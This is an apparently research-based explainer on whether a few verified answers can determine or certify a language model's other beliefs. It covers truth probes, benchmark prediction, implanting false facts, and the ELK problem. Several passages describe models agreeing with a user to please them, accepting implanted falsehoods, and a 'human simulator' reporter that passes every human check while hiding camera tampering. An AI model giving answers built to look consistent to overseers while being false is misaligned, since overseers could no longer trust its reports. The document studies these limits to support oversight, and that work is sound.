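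*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) develops their earlier paper *Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) and applies this idea to noisy data. To predict a customer's missing rating of a film, the method finds other customers who have rated it, and other films that all these customers and the target customer have rated. It removes some of the noise from this block of shared ratings, finds the combination of the other customers' ratings that best matches the target customer's, and applies the same combination to the other customers' ratings of the film.

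The method allows chances of zero and lets one rating's appearance depend on another's. Its guarantees instead require three things of the ratings:

- Apart from noise, the ratings have low rank.
- The noise averages zero given which ratings are known, so people can select films by their settled tastes but not by their mood on the day.
- The shared ratings reveal every taste that matters for the missing one.

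The last condition fails if Ana and Ben both give each drama a 3. Drama ratings then give no information about taste in horror, and any rating Cleo might give leaves the rank at 2. Chatterjee's condition for stable recovery has to cover matrices like this one, so it rules out large empty blocks. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such matrices by assumption.

Recovery under these weaker requirements on the sample needs more entries. When all the predictions use the same groups of customers and films, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their method needs about r/δ² times as many entries as recovery from a random sample, where r is the rank and δ is the error allowed on a scale from −1 to 1. For rank 5 and an error of 0.1, that is 500 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, their guarantee covers the error in each entry rather than only the average error.

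Agarwal and colleagues also simulated customers who all rate a common set of films and otherwise rate only films in their favourite genres. Their method had the lowest average error of the three they compared, although its results varied more from run to run. In a separate test with only one missing entry, their 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But they gave the method the correct rank, and a test with one missing entry is only weak evidence that the intervals are reliable when whole blocks are missing.

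Cleo may avoid horror films because of a strong dislike that neither Ana nor Ben shares and that doesn't affect drama ratings. The true rating would then be 1 instead of 3 and the matrix would have rank 3, but none of the known ratings would change. More drama ratings could show whether Cleo's taste in dramas is a mixture of Ana's and Ben's, but they couldn't reveal a dislike that affects only horror. To test for that, someone would have to persuade a few customers like Cleo to watch a horror film and rate it.

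## Whether a language model's beliefs have low-dimensional structure

We could fill in Cleo's missing rating only by assuming that a few tastes explain all the ratings. Similarly, if a few hidden quantities explained all of a language model's answers, a few verified answers could determine the rest. A *language model* is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its *beliefs* are the statements it treats as true when it answers questions or carries out tasks.

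Researchers have looked for low-dimensional structure in four different places. Each kind would let a few anchors determine something different:

| Where the structure would be | Anchors | What they would determine |
|---|---|---|
| The scores a model gives to possible continuations of many prompts | Some of these scores | The model's other outputs |
| The numbers inside the model as it reads a statement | Statements labelled true or false | The model's internal labels for other statements |
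| The results of many models on many questions | A new model's results on a few questions | Its score on the rest |
| The implications between a model's beliefs | A few of its beliefs | Its related beliefs |

None of these is the truth of an answer that nobody has checked.

### Rebuilding one prompt's outputs from others

To choose the next token, a model first computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, put these numbers in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a candidate next token. For example, if the row is "The capital of France" and the column is "is the city of" followed by "Paris", the entry is the logit of "Paris" after "The capital of France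 is the city of".

If the continuations are empty, the table has low rank by design, because the model computes all its logits from a list of a few thousand numbers. The design doesn't guarantee low rank for longer continuations, so Golowich and colleagues measured the rank in five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their largest tables had about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

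In a model called OLMo-7b, the singular values after the largest fell roughly in proportion to 1/i^0.536, where i is the position in the list. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table becomes, but when it is below 0.5, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table's size. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 0.5. An untrained model had an exponent of about 0.374, so the pattern comes from training.

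An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold of 0.5. In a very large table, the error of the best rank-r approximation would shrink like r^(−0.036), so halving it would take about 200 million times the rank. Even with 10,000 rows, this power law leaves about a quarter of the squared variation beyond the first 500 singular values. The rank needed for a given accuracy may therefore be very large, even though it doesn't have to grow with the table.

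But the approximation is good enough to imitate a model. Golowich and colleagues used a sample of continuations to find weights that made the rows of other prompts add up to a target prompt's row. To generate each new token, they appended the text so far to each of the other prompts and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. They generated five 15-token continuations for each of 50 target prompts. The token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those from any alternative they tried, including an earlier training stage of the same model. This remained true when the other prompts were nonsense strings of shuffled tokens, although the errors were larger.

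This is an approximate version of the row-and-column design. The anchors are logits, which anyone with suitable access can obtain without knowing whether an answer is right. If a model gives a high logit to the wrong capital for some country, an accurate completion reproduces that high logit.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a learner who can query a model's logits can learn the model efficiently if its table has exactly low rank. Samples of the model's text are not enough in general, because the text can follow a parity rule with random errors, and cryptographers assume that such rules are hard to find. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) notes that the logits have much more structure than the probabilities computed from them.

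### Directions that separate true statements from false ones

As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for statements labelled true and low for those labelled false. They call the list of weights a *truth direction*.

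The usual measure of a probe is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a model with 70 billion parameters, using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these subjects reached above 0.95 on that subject and worked well on the other four.

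The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as the lies. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 on the second test and a probe for honesty close to 1, so these probes tracked neither literal truth nor honesty.

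A probe trained on all the subjects and both kinds of lying did well on all of them. So a shared direction exists, but examples from one subject aren't enough to find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and subject-specific directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of the two. The model may not use the shared direction to produce its answers. In a smaller model, pushing the activations along most of the subject-specific directions increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while pushing them along the shared direction reduced it.

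Probes also fail on statements harder than those they were trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

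The results also depend on the layer and the prompt. In layers 4 to 10, a probe that was almost perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false statements above true ones when the statements contained "not". Asking the model whether a statement was correct rotated the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees. Poulis and colleagues tested models with only 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that probes trained on simple statements worked well on logical combinations and short questions, although only capable models had consistent truth directions.

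Even a probe that generalizes perfectly detects what the model treats as true, which may be false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accept false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false answers. For most kinds of implanted claim, the probes usually classified the falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false.

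Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, using examples labelled as false. These probes caught most falsehoods on subjects left out of the training. Even with correct labels on other subjects, they missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

### How many labelled statements a probe needs

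Each labelled statement rules out the truth directions that would give it the wrong label, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible directions. If the probe has p free parameters, enclosing a small region takes at least p + 1 boundaries, just as enclosing an area in the plane takes at least three lines. The probe therefore needs at least p + 1 well-placed labelled examples. The most useful examples are statements that the probe could easily misclassify, because their boundaries pass close to the true direction.

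The model that Poulis and colleagues mainly studied has 4,096 activations per layer. Multiplying all of a probe's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its labels, so a probe with 4,096 weights and no constant term has 4,095 free parameters and needs at least 4,096 examples. The same reasoning gives Anthony's minimum of n + 1 answers for a threshold rule with n inputs.

Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on only 700 to 1,400 examples. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit that few examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so the evidence that the probes work comes from testing them on statements left out of training. Many directions fit the training labels equally well. As with the support vector machine, the training method determines which one results, here by favoring small weights.

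A low-dimensional subspace reduces the number of labels needed to find the truth direction. Ying and colleagues report that the activations they studied, which are lists of 8,192 numbers, vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. If the truth direction lies in a known subspace of 100 dimensions, the minimum falls from 8,192 labelled examples to 100. If the direction itself were known, one label would show which end means "true". Finding the subspace takes many statements, but they don't need labels.

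When examples are chosen at random, general guarantees require a number of them roughly proportional to the dimension divided by the error rate. For 100 dimensions and a 5% error rate, that is around 2,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

The saving also depends on the subspace containing the direction that separates true statements from false ones on new subjects. Activations from statements about single cities may vary little along the direction that separates true counts from false ones. A probe confined to the subspace of those activations would then fail on counting, and more labelled statements about single cities would not reveal the problem.

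### Predicting a score from a few questions

Developers measure language models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes two methods from 2024 that run only part of a benchmark. Anchor Points selects questions by how closely models' results on them correlate. tinyBenchmarks adds item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

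*SparseEval* (2026) uses 20 to 100 anchor questions from each of six benchmarks and trains a small neural network to predict a model's score on the full benchmark. It reports rank correlations above 0.90 between predicted and true scores. On the measure it uses, a correlation of 0.90 means that the predicted scores put about 95% of pairs of models in the right order.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes this from a second task, completing a table of models' overall scores on many benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected such a table for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of its 11,172 cells filled. Completions of rank 2 predicted hidden scores best. If the table had exactly rank 2, it would have 2 × (84 + 133 − 2) = 430 degrees of freedom, and two well-chosen scores would determine the rest of a new model's scores. The first factor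 mostly reflects general ability, and the second separates subjects such as coding and competition mathematics.

Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps, but these parts were small. The one with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models, which allows at most five factors once the averages are removed. The test on hidden scores is therefore better evidence for rank 2.

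With five chosen benchmarks, the typical (median) error was 3.93 points. This figure is somewhat flattering, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table and counted the revealed scores as predictions with no error. In a stricter test, they predicted 27 models using only models released earlier and a few random scores from the new one:

| Scores revealed | Median error in points |
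|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Revealed scores again count as errors of zero. Some of these models had just over 20 scores, so revealing ten could make nearly half their errors zero automatically.

Developers mostly report scores on popular benchmarks, so the gaps in the table are not random. Predictions were worse for benchmarks that had few known scores or did not correlate closely with any other benchmark, and for models unlike the others in the table. The anchors therefore help least with a new model that has an unusual weakness.

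Even a perfect prediction of a model's score, such as 90% on 1,000 questions, wouldn't identify which 100 answers are wrong. Methods that choose anchor questions usually also need earlier models' marked answers to all the questions, so someone must already have a complete answer key. These methods let people test another model on fewer questions, but they can't be calibrated on questions whose answers nobody can check.

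### Facts that work in only one direction

If a model's beliefs constrained one another, learning one fact would change its answers about everything the fact implies. The *reversal curse* is an early counterexample. As *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) recounts, a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often can't say who Pfeiffer's son is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the names doesn't always give a fair test, because the original fact must imply the answer to the reversed question.

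Most language models learn by predicting each token from those before it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments to trace the reversal curse to this left-to-right order rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on facts in both orders largely removed the curse. However, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that a model trained to overcome the curse stores one fact that it can use in both directions. Their measurements suggest that it stores a separate entry for each direction, in which case changing one need not change the other.

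Studies of *ripple effects* examine what else changes when someone edits a fact in a model. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original study tested three methods that edit the model's parameters directly, and they averaged below 50% on related facts. An edit must also leave independent facts unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a player who changes teams, where facts that depend on the team should change but the player's nationality should not. The paper argues that the two aims interact, because one change to the parameters affects both kinds of fact.

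### How far an implanted belief spreads

Slocum and colleagues obtained much wider effects by training a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents about each. They then tested whether the model used each fact in practical tasks, questions about its consequences and rough numerical estimates. For the cake example, the tasks included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

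Most of the false facts carried over to all three kinds of test and persisted despite arguments against them. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Directly editing the model's parameters again performed poorly.

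This is the strongest evidence that beliefs change together, but the training gave the model more than one fact. The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and the description included reasons and possible consequences. The model may therefore have read some of the implications instead of working them out. Training on paraphrases of the description was less effective than training on varied documents.

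Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to accept whatever fact appeared in a special part of its prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on a new false fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training with 100 facts, and 86% after training with 10,000. When a user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact. But training on a single fact also made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, a change that the fact itself didn't imply.

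*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) shows how a model can repeat a new fact without using it. A model trained on the statement that a person is now a citizen of Japan can name the person's country. But when asked who the head of state of the person's country is, it often names the old country's. Models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of such two-step questions when they had to reply without written reasoning.

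Shi traces the failure to the middle layers, where the model looks up the country to answer the second step. Ordinary training changes the model's answer about the person's country, but those layers often still represent the old country. Replacing their activations with those for the new country largely restored the second step. Shi's method therefore trains the activations directly to match those for the new country. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and its last two rows show whether the edit left facts about other people or things intact.

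| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, using what the model already knew | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Two steps, after ordinary training on a new fact | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two steps, after Shi's method | 71 | 62 | 63 |
| Same kind of fact about others, after ordinary training | 42 | 26 | 33 |
| Same kind of fact about others, after Shi's method | 66 | 46 | 62 |

The last two rows include only facts that the model already had correct before the edit. Ordinary training thus often failed to update beliefs that the new fact implied should change, and often changed beliefs that it gave no reason to change.

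Larger and newer models have the same difficulty with facts they learned in their original training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning turned off. Each question required the model to combine facts it already knew, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Accuracy was 37% to 64% for two facts and at most 12% for four. If each additional fact independently had a 64% chance of success, accuracy for four facts would be 26%, so the actual drop is steeper.

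When the prompt supplied the facts instead, under invented names, all three models correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of the three-fact questions. A model allowed to reason in writing can put an intermediate answer into its text, where it is easier to use. The same model may therefore apply a belief when it writes out the steps but fail to use it in a quick reply, so a belief verified in one setting doesn't determine the related answers in the other.

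## Whether a few verified answers can certify the rest of a model's answers

Structure in a model's beliefs could help us predict what the model will answer, but not whether the answer is true. Another approach treats the answers as a completed puzzle. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes/no questions, people have verified some of the answers, and we know rules that relate the answers to one another. We might hope to argue as follows:

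1. The true answers obey the known constraints.
2. The model's answers obey them too.
3. The answers that people have verified are correct.
4. The verified answers include at least one from every difference set between the true answers and any other set of answers that obeys the constraints.

Therefore, all the model's answers are true.

The argument is valid by the hitting equivalence. If any of the model's answers were wrong, the wrong answers together would form a difference set, so at least one of them would be among the verified answers. Premise 3 rules this out.

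This proof doesn't use premise 1, but we need that premise to establish premise 4. Nobody can list the difference sets directly without knowing the truth. A solver can show only that exactly one set of answers obeys the constraints and fits the verified answers, and that set is the truth only if the truth obeys the constraints.

### False constraints, contradictions and bad checks

Few rules about the world hold without exception. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. This works for arithmetic, but it fails for one of the paper's example questions, which asks for some cities that get less rainfall than Boston and has many correct answers. We could keep only rules of logic, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. These always hold, but they connect fewer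 claims and so leave more rival solutions.

The model's answers may also contradict one another, as the failures on reversed and two-step questions suggest. A program can find contradictions without access to the correct answers. Each contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and changing a correct answer to match a wrong one can make the whole set consistent but less accurate. Even after a good repair, the argument covers only the repaired list, not the model's answers to reworded questions.

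The verified answers may be wrong too. Extra anchors can correct a few errors, as they did in the Latin squares, but they help much less when the same mistake affects many checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models as judges on about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

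### Answers that match what people would believe

Premise 4 fails if some false set of answers obeys the constraints and agrees with the truth wherever people can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how such a set could arise. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Its developers add a *reporter*, a part that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would fit all these labels:

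- The *direct translator* answers from what the prediction system has worked out about the room.
- The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that no person could tell. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. The two reporters differ only on questions that people would get wrong. If people verify only answers they can get right, no number of verified answers can distinguish the two. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

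Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they don't show that it would be the human simulator. But a certificate has to rule out the human simulator, and the verified answers can't do that alone.

Constraints that link checkable claims to uncheckable ones might let a few verified answers certify the rest. For example, people could compare two nearly identical situations that both involve tampering, where the tampering is obvious in only one. A model that reports what a human would believe would mention tampering only in the obvious case, and the mismatch would look suspicious. But a model could also give whatever answers look consistent under every check that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They call this argument far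 from watertight, and think that for some checks honest answers might take much less computation than consistent false ones.

Some claims that can't be checked now can also be checked later. If the thief put a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, people learn that the diamond was gone all along. Checking answers against such later evidence rules out a reporter that copies what people believed at the time, but not one that predicts what people will believe after seeing all the evidence. The second reporter is still wrong about a theft that never leaves a trace. The evidence may also arrive too late for the decision that depended on the answer.

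Better checking tools also rule out some reporters. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then reveal what happened. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer would fail this test. AI assistants could extend people's understanding further, and each extension would rule out reporters that rely on a more limited understanding. But a reporter that draws the best conclusions people's improved understanding allows would pass every test, and could still miss tampering that depends on physics nobody has understood.

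The remaining replies involve influencing which reporter training selects instead of adding anchors. Developers could, for example, penalize complexity, since a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a way to convert one description into another. Christiano and colleagues object that translation could become the more complex task if the prediction system is large enough and describes the world very differently from people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to test whether a reporter's internal activity helps another model predict human behaviour, which would suggest that the reporter is simulating people. Such methods may make an honest reporter more likely, but confidence in its honesty would rest on a judgement about training rather than a proof.

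### Looking for coherent answers without labels

Researchers have tested how far coherence can go with no verified answers at all. The method of Wen and colleagues, *internal coherence maximization*, starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It looks for the true/false labels with the highest score, where

score = α × Σ log P(label | its question and all the other labelled examples) − contradictions.

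The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight relative to the number of contradictions. The search works as follows:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable, given the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
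5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether writing correct code or cheating on its tests is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The model's predictions connect the pairs, because someone who labels honesty as more harmless will probably say the same of correct code. The predictions also favour this labelling over its exact reverse, whereas the contradiction count is the same for both.

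The table compares the accuracy of models on new questions after they received different labels.

| Task | Answer key or human labels | Coherence method |
|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

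People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the method can produce better labels than people can. But it doesn't certify the model's answers. In the maths task, 23% of the resulting model's judgements were wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. The method also did no better than guessing when the researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no reason to expect. Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

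Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain that the missing supervision comes from the model's pretraining text. They prove an accuracy guarantee for a related method that also uses some labels. The guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the true answers. The guaranteed accuracy is the accuracy on the labels minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 answers a 90% probability given the earlier ones, and the answers match all 600 available labels, the guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence is only about 49%, less than the 60% of answers that people have already verified. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample, which they can't be if some questions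 are uncheckable.

The pretraining text contains many points of view, and more than one can be coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the method to recover the opinions of people in different countries. Accuracy on one opinion survey was 71.7%, compared with 71.2% using real labels, although some countries showed no gain. This is a success when the aim is to describe opinions, but it also shows that a coherent set of answers can describe what a group believes rather than what is true.

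### What the stress tests found

Simpler methods do almost as well. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had a model label some examples, put those labeled examples in the prompt for the next round, and enforced consistency between rounds. Training on these labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what the task is, since even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the corresponding gap for prompting.

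They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task used the answer key. The rule required answers to the same question to receive the same label if their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. Under the rule, a model that labels one of them false also gets the other three right. The result for that task therefore doesn't show what coherence can do without labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original program on the task of choosing the better reply, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and nobody would have known when to stop without an answer key.

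*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler method and several kinds of probe under harder conditions. When the prompt included a character agreeing with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, most methods' labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even when the question in the prompt was about the facts. The methods' scores for political value judgements were also nearly as confident as their scores for maths, although value judgements may have no true answer.

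Adding labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, helped only in some cases. A probe trained on these labels alone best distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the other methods' training examples were safe. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one. Methods that combined the easy labels with coherence were also unreliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they have no answer key.

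*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) measures how verified answers affect the accuracy of unverified answers on the same task. The study combines 13 AI agents' answers to multiple-choice questions by estimating each agent's reliability. Fixing 1% to 20% of the answers to their true values changed accuracy on the rest by at most 0.1 percentage points on a broad knowledge test and at most 2 points on any of the four tests. No constraint linked the questions, so a verified answer could affect the others only by slightly changing the estimates of the agents' reliability.

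Labels were much more useful for choosing an agent. On the knowledge test, the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions was right about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the agents' answers combined without labels. The labels give an expected accuracy for similar questions, but they don't certify any particular answer.

### Six hundred checkable claims and four hundred others

To see what links to uncheckable claims can add, suppose people can check 600 of 1,000 true/false claims. Agree/disagree constraints connect these 600 into one component and the 400 uncheckable claims into another.

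If no constraint joins the two components, verifying all 600 checkable claims fixes none of the 400, because flipping all 400 answers breaks no constraint. One reliable cross-link would fix them all. But suppose each available cross-link is right only 90% of the time, and we follow the majority. With three independent links, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

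3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With five links, the probability falls to about 0.9%. Because the 400 claims are either all correct or all wrong, a 2.8% risk means a 2.8% chance that all of them are wrong, not that about 11 of them are.

These figures depend on the links failing independently. Suppose instead that half of each link's errors come from one shared cause, which makes all the links wrong together 5% of the time. For example, they might all depend on the camera being intact. The table shows the chance that the majority is wrong.

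| Cross-links | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 10% |

If links can share an error, adding more of them can't reduce the risk below the chance of that error. Their agreement is also much weaker evidence. When three links agree, they are wrong about 0.14% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5.8% of the time if half of their errors are shared.

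It is hard to tell from the votes alone whether a group agrees because it is right. Six of Berti-Equille's agents used the same weak model. A standard method that judges reliability by agreement gave the same answer as most of this group on 98.8% of the knowledge questions, and the group was right only 47% of the time. On this test, counting agents that share a model as roughly one vote usually helped when the largest group was weaker than the others, but usually hurt when that group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell these cases apart without labels.

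### A certified subset and a list of open claims

Even when the verified answers don't fix all the others, they may certify some of them. A claim is certified if a solver proves that it belongs to the backbone, meaning that only one value is possible. If the solver finds that both values are possible, or runs out of time, the claim remains uncertified.

This weaker conclusion needs only correct constraints and correct verified answers. The truth is then one of the sets of answers the solver has to consider, so every certified value is true, even if the model's answers are inconsistent. If the human simulator's answers obey the constraints and fit the verified answers, they are also among those sets, so every claim on which they differ from the truth stays open. But the open claims may be the ones people most want to settle, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

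Suppose the 400 uncheckable claims form two components, of 150 and 250 claims. A rule of logic ties the 150 to a verified claim, but only the 90% links connect the 250 to verified claims. People can then certify 750 claims and list 250 as open, with the two possible sets of answers and an estimate of which is more likely. They should record which constraints each certified claim depends on, so that they know what to withdraw if a constraint turns out to be false. If any one of the open claims later becomes checkable, verifying it will settle all 250.
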